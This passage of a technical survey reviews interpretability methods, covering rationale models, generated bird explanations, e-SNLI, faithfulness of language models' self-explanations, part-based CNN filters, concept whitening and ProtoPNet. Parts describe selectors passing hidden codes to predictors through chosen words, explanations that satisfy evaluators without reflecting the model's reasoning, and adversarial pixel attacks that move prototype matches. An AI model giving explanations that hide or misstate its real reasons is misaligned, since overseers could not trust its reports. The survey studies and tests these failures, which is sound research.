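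Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the selector can satisfy the third network and still use its code. It could select all the relevant phrases, plus the first word of a positive review or the first two words of a negative one. The predictor could then ignore the phrases and rely on the opening words. This longer rationale would mislead a reader more than a lone comma, because it would look much more sensible.

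Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, prevents the code by training the predictor only on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn what the selector's choices mean. On MNIST, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and 86.7% under the independent evaluator. They also asked two radiologists to rank four methods by the regions each had selected in 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

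Training or scoring with random selections still misses a subtler kind of signalling, or encoding. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the input has three binary features, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label usually copies $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. A selector limited to one feature can use $c$ to choose between $a$ and $b$, then show only the chosen feature. The independent evaluator scores this above an explanation that always shows $c$. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk, and an explanation that shows only the scan omits the blood test. Puli and colleagues proved that their score, STRIPE-X, always ranks explanations without encoding above those with it.

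Liu and colleagues train an attacker to find words in a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. They then train the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it sees those words. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary predictor, but only about half the time against one trained this way, as random guessing would. The selector's words also matched people's choices better, with an overlap score on hotel reviews about service rising from 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100. The model without this training had been 97.5% accurate on those reviews, so high accuracy doesn't show that the selector has found the right words.

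None of these repairs explains how the selector chooses. Zheng, Booth and colleagues describe a selector that classifies a review with a black box, then shows the review's three most positive or most negative words, depending on the result. Its rationales would all look reasonable without revealing why the black box reached its answer.

They also measured how predictable real selectors are by replacing single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "author" for "writer". Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed after 33.5% of replacements in the more accurate of two models and 22.6% in the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning matched selections to the original and altered sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, close to chance. Some instability is harmless,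 since a review may contain several phrases that each justify the label. But people who cannot predict the selector's choices do not understand that half of the model.

### Writing a sentence about a bird

A selector can only reuse words from its input, so it cannot explain a photograph in words. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to write explanations for CUB. For a western grebe, the explanation might cite the bird's long white neck and red eye. A classifier with 84% accuracy supplies the species first. A text generator then receives the species and the photograph's features and writes the rest. It learns from sentences that people had written to describe the photographs, and it minimises:

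$$-\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[p(C\mid \tilde w)\big]$$

The first term trains the generator to predict each next word $w_{t+1}$ of a human description, given the image $I$ and the species $C$. For the second term, the generator produces a sentence $\tilde w$, and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward increases with the probability the classifier assigns to the correct species. For a bronzed cowbird, mentioning the red eye therefore leads to a larger reward than mentioning black feathers, which many birds have.

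Hendricks and colleagues compared this model with one that received only the photograph and one that received only the species name. They ranked all 200 species by how closely people's descriptions of them matched each generated sentence, and recorded where the correct species came. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the explanations for 91 photographs from five versions of the system:

| What the text generator received | Average rank of the correct species (of 200) | Bird watchers' average rank (of 5) |
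| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph only | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Species name only | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Both, with the reward | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full model did best, but the model that never received the photograph came second with the bird watchers. It wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, so a sentence can evidently satisfy experts without depending on the image. For example, it wrote "a red spot on its head" even for downy woodpeckers that had none.

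The reward encourages such mistakes, because the generator is given the species name and is rewarded for making it easy to identify from the sentence. The separate classifier identified the species from 22% of people's descriptions and 59% of the full model's sentences. That classifier was trained on human sentences and stays fixed, so the generator can't signal the species through a private punctuation code, but it can mention features that are typical of the species and absent from the photograph.

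Hendricks and colleagues tested this by giving the model the wrong species label. The model described a Baltimore oriole as orange with a black head when the label was correct, but described the same photograph as showing "a red belly green head and a yellow throat" when the label was "painted bunting". The explanations contradict each other about the head, and the bird has no green on it. The photograph still had some effect, since red and yellow are close to the oriole's real colour. The demonstration used only three photographs, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

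A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), adds a critic that breaks each sentence into phrases such as "red eye" and checks whether each one fits the image. This could catch the green head, but it could not show whether the classifier had used the head at all. Hendricks and colleagues do not claim that the original system shows this either. They call its sentences justifications, as opposed to "introspection", which would describe how the model reached its output.

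### Explaining before predicting

In the bird system, deleting the explanation would leave the label unchanged. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried the reverse order, in which the model writes the explanation first and the label depends on it. They used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" implies "A man is touching a truck", and a paid worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Camburu and colleagues collected such explanations for the whole dataset and trained models in both orders.

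In predict-then-explain, a classifier chooses the label and a text generator then writes a reason for it. In explain-then-predict, one network writes the explanation and another receives only that text and chooses the label. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, with partial credit:

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
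| Labels only | 84.01% | none produced |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but gave much better explanations. The order accounts for only part of the jump from 35% to 64%, because the best model also had attention, which the predict-then-explain model lacked. It is fairer to compare 35% with the 50% reached by the explain-first model without attention. Even these two models were selected differently. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the explain-first model for how well it predicted the text of human explanations.

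In explain-then-predict, the second network receives only the explanation, so its label must depend on that text. Label signalling is still possible, because the wording of an explanation often reveals the label. A network that received only the human explanations chose the right label 96.83% of the time. Many workers had used stock phrases, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" when one sentence neither entailed nor contradicted the other. Camburu and colleagues had 11% of the explanations rewritten because they followed such templates too closely, but ordinary wording can carry the same cues. The models' labels were also right more often than their explanations, so the second network must sometimes have produced a correct label from a faulty explanation.

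There is a good argument for asking for explanations anyway. A network that received only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not do the task properly, still labelled 66 of 100 pairs correctly. When Camburu and colleagues trained a similar network to write explanations, only about 7 in 100 explanations were correct. Shortcuts that lead to the right label usually don't produce a correct explanation, so a wrong explanation can expose a model that got the answer by luck.

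### When language models explain their own answers

Large language models will explain an answer on request, without special training. They usually answer first, so the explanation does not affect the answer, just as in the bird system. Puli and colleagues applied STRIPE-X to a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews and found encoding there too.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can explain its answer by editing the input so that the answer changes. For a positive review that praises "superb" acting, the model might replace "superb" with "wooden", and the researchers then check whether it still rates the review as positive. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked, after controlling for the dataset, the model family and the prompt. The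 edits stayed close to the original text, and those of larger models overlapped more with the words that people considered important.

A successful edit shows that changing a word can change the answer, but it doesn't show that the word produced the original answer. Replacing "superb" with "wooden" would change almost any sentiment classifier's answer. A model could therefore do well on this test by understanding film reviews, with no insight into its own computation. Larger models' reasons may also match people's more closely simply because larger models are better at the task.

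*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that is harder to pass this way. Other models try to predict how the first model will answer similar inputs, with and without its explanation. For every model in the study, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11.0% to 36.5%. For instance, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% would reduce the number of wrong predictions by a third.

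This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but it doesn't show that a given explanation named the factor that decided a given answer. An explanation that cites a loan applicant's income would help predict the model's decisions even if the model relied on the applicant's postcode, as long as income and postcode are correlated. Also, for the best models, about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

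Findings conflict on whether larger models explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the weakest models gave the least useful explanations, but that beyond a modest level of ability, size made no consistent difference. Of the three earlier studies it cites, one found that explanations improved with size, one found that they got worse, and one had mixed results. The tests measure different things, so larger models could be better at finding an edit that works without being better at describing their own criteria.

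*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests do not suit language models. Many of them rest on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also lower its accuracy. Because some answers might change without any edit, researchers using the edit test would also have to run the unedited input several times.

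## Can training make each feature map stand for one object part or concept?

A network that generates written explanations still computes its answer from features that people cannot interpret, so researchers have also tried to train each feature to respond to something a person would recognise. In an ordinary convolutional network, a single filter in a late layer may respond to both a cat's head and its legs. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each late-layer filter to respond to one object part, without using part labels. A later method, concept whitening, starts from concepts that people have named.

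### A template for every position

For each square $\mu$ of a filter's $n$-by-$n$ feature map, Zhang and colleagues wrote down a template, which is the ideal map for a part located at that square:

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\Big)$$

The distance $\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1$ is the number of steps up, down, left or right from $\mu$ to $[i,j]$. $\beta$ is 4, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. The template is highest at $\mu$ and falls to $-\tau$ further away. On VGG-16's 14-by-14 grid, its positive area extends three steps from the peak. A single negative template, with $-\tau$ in every square, covers photographs that don't contain the part.

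The fit between a feature map $x$ and a template $T$ is

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big)$$

where $Z_T$ adds up the same exponential over all the training maps. Take a 3-by-3 grid and two maps with the same total activation, one with a clean peak and one with a scattered response:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad x_{\text{scattered}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

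On this grid a template has the value 1 at its own square, $-1/3$ one step away and $-1$ everywhere else, in units of $\tau$. The sums in the exponent are:

| Template | Clean peak | Scattered response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 6 | −2 |
| Top left or bottom right | −6 | −2 |
| Middle of any side | −2 | −3.3 |
| Top right or bottom left | −6 | −6 |
| Negative (part absent) | −6 | −6 |

If we set $\tau$ to 1 and treat the $Z_T$ as equal, the centre template has a probability above 99% given the clean map. Three templates are tied at about 24% each given the scattered map.

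The filter loss turns this difference into a training signal. It is the negative mutual information between the feature maps and the templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information is high when it is clear which template a map matches. Zhang and colleagues showed that minimising this loss reduces uncertainty about whether the part is present and where it is.

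A blank map scores zero against every template, so its fit to each one depends only on $Z_T$. The negative template has the lowest possible value in every square, so it has the smallest $Z_T$ and fits a blank map best.

### Why the method needs no part labels

Training assigns each filter to the category whose photographs activate it most. For a photograph in that category, the loss pushes the feature map towards the template centred on its current strongest response. For any other photograph, it pushes the map towards the negative template. Training needs only ordinary image labels. The filter's "part" is whatever it already responded to most strongly, and a person can name it afterwards.

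The network also masks each feature map. It finds the strongest response, multiplies the map by the matching template, and sets negative values to zero, which removes activity far from the peak.

The loss does not require the peak to fall on the same part in different photographs. A filter could respond to the head of a standing bird and the wing of a flying one, and still produce a single clear peak in each photograph. The loss discourages such mixtures only when both parts are visible at once, because the map then has two peaks.

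### Testing the part filters

Zhang and colleagues modified four networks and tested them on animal photographs with labelled parts. The photographs came from three datasets: six kinds of animal from PASCAL VOC Part, 30 kinds from ImageNet's detection dataset, and the birds in CUB, which they treated as a single class.

They measure part interpretability by checking whether the image region corresponding to a filter's strongest 0.5% of activations overlaps a labelled part. The filter's score is the share of photographs in which it matches the part it matches most often. On the PASCAL animals, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet.

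Location instability measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark, such as a bird's head, varies across photographs. The distance is expressed as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Instability fell from 0.137 to 0.076 for VGG-16 on CUB. The measure is imperfect because a filter that always peaked in the middle of the picture could also score fairly well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, added better controls. The interpretable networks had one more convolutional layer than the originals, so they gave the ordinary networks an extra layer too. They also trained networks with the mask but without the filter loss. The location instability on the PASCAL animals was:

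| Network | Ordinary, extra layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The mask accounts for almost all of the improvement in the top layer. The filter loss has a clearer effect on the maps before masking. In VGG-16, 37% of the activation fell inside the mask's positive area without the loss, and 57% with it. So the loss concentrates the responses, but over 40% of the activation still lies outside the highlighted region.

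The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the task was to tell one kind of animal from random images, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39% on PASCAL and from 98.91% to 96.51% on CUB. When the task was to tell the six PASCAL animals apart, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60%, and VGG-S's rose from 78.15% to 86.13%. The ordinary networks in this comparison lacked the extra layer, which may explain some of the gain.

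### An eye, or a cat's eye?

The loss trains each filter to respond to one part of one category. Zhang and colleagues assume that categories do not share parts, reasoning that a dog's eye and a cat's eye look different in context. A filter labeled "eye" may therefore also indicate "cat". In one test, they classified photographs as birds or random images using only the strongest response of a single filter. Filters from the interpretable VGG-16 were right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 72.1% for ordinary filters. These filters detect birds as well as parts of birds, so they have the same ambiguity as a unit for "red" or "cardinal".

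Knowing where a filter responds also doesn't tell us what the network uses it for. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier network that identified lipstick in photographs of faces partly from the eyes. A filter in such a network could respond to eyes in every photograph and pass every test of location. It would be correctly named "eye", but the network would be using it as evidence of lipstick.

The method also assumes one object per photograph, and it does not suit textures, because stripes or speckled plumage produce responses all over an animal. With many categories, each gets few filters. If VGG-16 divided its 512 filters among the 200 species in CUB, each species would have two or three. The method also has trouble with relations such as "the bill is longer than the head", which have no single location for a template to match.

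### Dropping the single peak

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the templates so that filters could also represent large or irregular regions, such as the sky behind a bird. They divide a layer's filters into groups and train the filters in each group to respond in the same places:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k}\frac{W_k}{W_k + B_k}$$

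The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images, plus 1. $W_k$ adds up the similarities within group $k$, counting each pair in both orders and each filter with itself, and $B_k$ adds up the similarities between that group's filters and the filters outside it. The loss falls when filters resemble the rest of their group and differ from filters in other groups. Suppose there are two groups of two filters, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. If filters in different groups have a correlation of 0.5, each fraction is $7.6/13.6 = 0.56$. If that correlation drops to $-0.2$, each fraction rises to $7.6/10.8 = 0.70$. After each pass through the training images, a clustering algorithm reassigns the filters to groups.

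Shen and colleagues measured how widely each filter's responses spread over different labelled parts, and how much of the image the filters covered together. At the same coverage, their filters were more consistent than ordinary filters and those trained with templates. They also covered more of the image. Accuracy on single PASCAL animals was 97.12% for VGG-16, about halfway between the template version and the ordinary network. On the six-animal task it was 87.51%, lower than both the template version and the ordinary network. Their method also worked on networks with skip connections, which Zhang and colleagues had left out of their tests.

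This loss rewards the filters in a group for responding alike, but like the filter loss, it doesn't require them to respond to the same part in every photograph. A group whose filters all respond to heads in some photographs and legs in others would satisfy it fully.

### From part filters to a decision tree

Even perfectly consistent filters would not explain a prediction, because a reader also needs to know how much each one contributed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, took networks trained with the filter loss and approximated the score for one photograph as a sum over filters:

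$$y \approx \sum_d g_d\,x_d + b$$

The value $x_d$ is the strength of filter $d$'s response, and $g_d$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that response. As in a SENN, the coefficients change from one image to the next, but here they come from the classifier's gradients rather than a separate relevance network.

The tree starts with one leaf per training photograph, holding that photograph's coefficients. The algorithm repeatedly merges similar nodes. Each merged node keeps an average set of coefficients and drops filters that matter little, so it describes a "decision mode" that many photographs share. One mode might classify standing birds mostly by their heads, and another might classify flying birds by their wings. A person assigns each filter to a part, and adding up the filters' contributions by part explains a classification in terms of heads, wings and tails.

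For VGG-16 on CUB, the level of the tree just below the root had about five modes, few enough for a reader to take in. However, their estimated contributions overlapped with the network's image-specific ones by only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. At a level with about 430 nodes, the overlap rose to just 0.37. Classifying photographs with the five modes gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with the network's 96.5%.

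The tree was more accurate for whole parts than for individual filters. Zhang and colleagues removed the activations of all the filters assigned to a part and compared the change in the score with the tree's estimate. The error averaged 1.3% of the typical score. Errors for individual filters can cancel when added up, so the totals for "breast" or "tail" are more trustworthy than the estimates for each filter. The leaves match the image-specific contributions perfectly only because each leaf stores the coefficients of a single photograph. Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation.

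### Concept whitening

All of these methods leave the naming until the end. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) instead choose the concepts beforehand and assign each one to an axis of a layer's activation space. Their module replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each filter's activations, and works in two stages.

It first whitens the activations, which means that it centres them, removes the correlations between axes and gives every axis the same variance:

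$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the module is free to choose the rotation $Q$ that best lines up the axes with the concepts:

$$\max_Q \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{z\in C_j} q_j^\top\,\psi(z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^\top Q = I$$

The set $C_j$ holds the activations for $n_j$ example images of concept $j$, and $q_j$ is the axis reserved for that concept.

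A layer might have two filters, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. Relative to the mean, airplane photographs average $(2, 1)$ and bed photographs average $(1, 2)$. The cosine similarity of these averages is 0.8, so they point in similar directions. Whitening divides the data by 1.34 along the diagonal where they vary most and by 0.45 along the other diagonal, which makes the two averages perpendicular. A rotation then moves the airplane average to $(2.24, 0)$ and the bed average to $(0, 2.24)$, so each axis represents one concept.

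The network trains on its main task as usual, with a dataset that needs no concept labels, and after every 20 batches the rotation is updated using a separate set of concept images. Chen and colleagues classified scenes from the Places365 dataset and took concepts such as "airplane" from cropped objects in the MS COCO dataset. They started from trained networks, which needed only one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four networks they tested, and the largest drop was from 54.5% to 53.9%.

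One test of concept whitening divided the similarity between a network's representations of images of different concepts by the similarity between those of the same concept. The ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 after concept whitening. Training an ordinary network to classify the concepts on chosen axes reduced it only to 0.85, so learning to detect concepts does not by itself separate their representations.

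An axis's label can be accurate in a late layer but misleading in an early one. In the second layer, the images highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". In the sixteenth layer, the top images were airplanes, and the photograph of the bed had moved to the "bed" axis.

### The axes without names

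Chen and colleagues checked whether the network uses an axis by shuffling the axis's values between images and measuring how much the loss increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the network worse at recognizing airfields but not bedrooms. This is better evidence that the network uses the axis than looking at the images that activate it most, although shuffling, like deletion, can give the later layers unfamiliar inputs.

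The same test can show that important axes remain unnamed. Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions, with one axis for "age under 20" and another for "size at least 10 mm". Age had almost no importance, and size ranked at about the top quarter of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis was number 76, which they had not aligned with any concept, so a report that listed only the named axes would have omitted it. Its top images suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, which doctors also examine, but that is again a guess from examples.

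*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adapts concept whitening to preserve parent-child relations between concepts, which strict separation would lose. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies whitening to networks that classify crystals.

### Airplanes and sky

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forcing all axes to be uncorrelated may be too strict for concepts that often appear together, such as airplanes and sky. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) identify a related problem: whitening fits each axis to the average of its example images, so the "airplane" axis also picks up sky. Suppose that 90% of airplane photographs show sky, compared with 30% of other photographs. If the effects of the two concepts on the activations add, the average activations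 of the two groups differ by the effect of an airplane plus 0.6 times the effect of sky.

The method estimates all the concepts' effects at once with a regression, which separates the airplane's contribution from the sky's. It then trains small networks on top of a frozen image-and-text model to make the resulting directions overlap less. Rotation alone could not reduce this overlap, because it doesn't change the angles between directions. This limit applies to *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), which rotates a frozen model's activations so that a few axes describe each image.

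Zhou and Gerych tested 256 concepts on photographs of object types that the small networks had not trained on. Their method reduced the typical overlap between directions to 0.057, from 0.124 when the same training was applied to group averages. They also added up the directions for ten of a photograph's attributes and used the sum to search for that photograph among 278. It appeared in the top five 72.8% of the time, up from 62.0%. They did not run concept whitening itself. A language model supplied the concept labels, so some may be wrong, and the regression cannot correct for a concept missing from the list.

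The purer directions were worse at detecting their own concepts than plain group averages were, scoring 0.868 against 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sky is useful evidence of an airplane, so a direction that includes some sky finds more airplanes. Choosing directions by how well they detect a concept can therefore favour directions that mix it with something else.

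## Can a network classify images by comparing their parts with stored examples?

A prototype network learns from class labels alone, whereas concept whitening needs a person to choose the concepts and supply example images. The network stores vectors, each copied from a patch of a training photograph, and scores a new photograph by how closely its parts match them. The explanation shows the matched patches side by side, so a user can see, for example, that the network matched the head of the bird in the new photograph with the head of a sparrow in a training photograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. Rudin, who was on the team, later offered it as the answer for images.

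### From patches to a species score

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16. These layers turn a CUB photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each vector represents one patch of the photograph and has 128, 256 or 512 entries. Every species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, so the model has 2,000 prototypes for CUB's 200 species.

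The network measures the squared distance $d$ between a patch vector $z$ and a prototype $p$, and converts it to a similarity:

$$d = \|z-p\|^2, \qquad s(z,p) = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Only very close matches score highly. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.21, while distances of 0.1, 1 and 4 give about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.22.

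For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity among the 49 locations $l$. The score for species $k$ is a weighted sum of those maxima:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\max_{l}\, s(z_l, p_j)$$

*Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes prototype networks in general by the same steps, but allows other similarity functions. Taking the maximum lets a head prototype match a head anywhere in the picture, but it also discards information. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, points out that the networks cannot count how often a prototype occurs or represent how the matched parts relate to each other.

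In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match for a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

### Training, and turning vectors into pictures

Training has three stages. In the first, the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together by minimising

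$$\mathcal{L}_y \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p\,\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\|z-p\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \min_{p\,\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\|z-p\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $z$ runs over the patches of photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that photograph's species. The middle term is the clustering loss, which pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the correct species. The last term is the separation loss, which pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species.

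At this point a prototype is a learned vector that is not yet tied to any image. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues proved that confident, correct predictions stay correct after this replacement as long as the prototypes move only a little. The third stage retrains the final weights and pushes the weights connecting each prototype to other species towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a cardinal because it does not look like a jay".

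The loss does not require a species' ten prototypes to differ from each other, because one close prototype is enough to satisfy the clustering term. Several may therefore represent the same training patch. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) trained a ProtoPNet on CUB and found 63 pairs of identical prototypes within species, and another 93 pairs that were nearly identical.

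### Accuracy on CUB

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks trained on the same photographs, which they had cropped to the bird using CUB's bounding boxes:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Plain network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

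The largest loss in accuracy is 3.5 points, and the two VGG networks gain accuracy. This is good support for Rudin's claim that a network can be interpretable without losing much accuracy, at least on photographs already cropped to the bird. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets reached between 72.7% and 75.7%. Adding up the scores of three networks raised accuracy to 80.8% on full photographs and 84.8% on cropped ones, though the two sets of networks differed slightly. But a combined network has 30 prototypes per species, so its explanations are three times as long.

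### Two kinds of similarity

The second training stage guarantees that each prototype comes from a real patch, but it does not show which properties of the patch the vector encodes. A patch with a red, webbed foot could match other patches because of the color, the webbing, or some property that no person would think of.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on CUB.

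In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, and searched for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere, such as to the stomach:

$$\max_{\delta}\; s_{\text{stomach}}(x+\delta) - s_{\text{head}}(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, too little for a person to notice. The altered photograph still received the right species label, but the head prototype now matched the stomach, sometimes more strongly than it had matched the head. The attack moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of 200 random test photographs for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34. Any other location counted as a target, so not every success was as obvious an error as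 matching a head prototype to a stomach.

Training on attacked photographs cut the success rates to 34% and 27%. It also cut accuracy by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18.

An attack like this has to be deliberate, and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to similar ones. The second experiment is more worrying because it shows a problem that could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint compression artefacts, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed photographs. The networks identified 80% to 82% of test photographs prepared in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the originals, so they were clearly using the artefacts. A photograph's similarity to its best-matching prototype dropped sharply when it appeared without compression, although a person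 would hardly see a difference.

Any network might have learned this shortcut, but ProtoPNet's explanation hid it. A user would have seen a bird's head next to another bird's head, with a high similarity score and no mention of compression. The same problem could arise in medical images from hospitals with different scanners, where users are less likely to notice it. Randomly compressing half the training photographs of every species largely restored accuracy on the originals and made the similarities less erratic, but this fix requires someone to suspect the artefact first.

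User studies point the same way, with people often disagreeing with a network about which patches are alike.

### Is the box in the right place?

ProtoPNet's explanations also include a box on the photograph. To place it, the software enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. This method assumes that each vector describes only the pixels underneath it. One grid square covers 32 by 32 pixels, but every convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions in the layer before. After many layers, a vector can depend on most of the photograph. A box around the head may therefore mark a match that depended a good deal on the wing or the background.

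Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised these boxes in 2023, and Sacha and colleagues designed a benchmark for the problem, both of which Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, take up. The test adds noise to the pixels outside the box. If the box really contains everything that produced the similarity score $s$, the score and the box should hardly change:

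$$\text{score change} = \frac{|s - s'|}{s}, \qquad \text{box change} = 1 - \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

Here $s'$ and $B'$ are the score and the box after the noise. If the score of a head match falls from 4 to 3, the score change is 25%, and pixels outside the box must have contributed to the match. Hooker and colleagues showed that deletion tests can exaggerate such effects, but the noise here is mild.

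Schlinge and colleagues replaced the enlarged grid with a method that traces the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. The results were still mixed, and ProtoPNet's matches depended on wider regions than the method highlighted. A better visualization has limited benefit if the match itself depends on scattered pixels.

The alternative is to change the network. Elhadri and colleagues list one approach that trains it to produce the same similarity map when everything except the highlighted part is masked. Patch-only networks, such as MedicalPatchNet for chest X-rays, go furthest by classifying every patch separately and averaging the results. Pixels outside a patch cannot affect that patch's prediction, so the map of predictions is correct by construction. But such a network cannot compare distant patches, for instance to measure the heart's width relative to the chest's.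 It also has no stored examples, so its map shows which patches affected the result but not what they resemble.

### Saying what a prototype responds to

Nauta and colleagues add a short text to each prototype, saying how much hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture matter to it. They weaken one property of a photograph, for example by shifting the hues or warping the shapes along a wave, and measure how far its similarity to the prototype falls at the same location. A large fall means the property mattered. To describe the prototype as a whole, they average the results over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well.

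One prototype showed a red, webbed foot, and the method scored hue as far more important than shape. The prototype's closest matches from other species had red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. These corrections are useful because a person would probably have guessed wrong about which features mattered in both cases.

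The evidence comes from changing the input and observing the network, which makes it better than a guess from pictures. It covers only five properties, and they overlap, since smoothing away texture also blurs shapes slightly. One of the checks is hard to interpret because Nauta and colleagues conclude that the averages do not differ significantly between training and test photographs, but report tiny p-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

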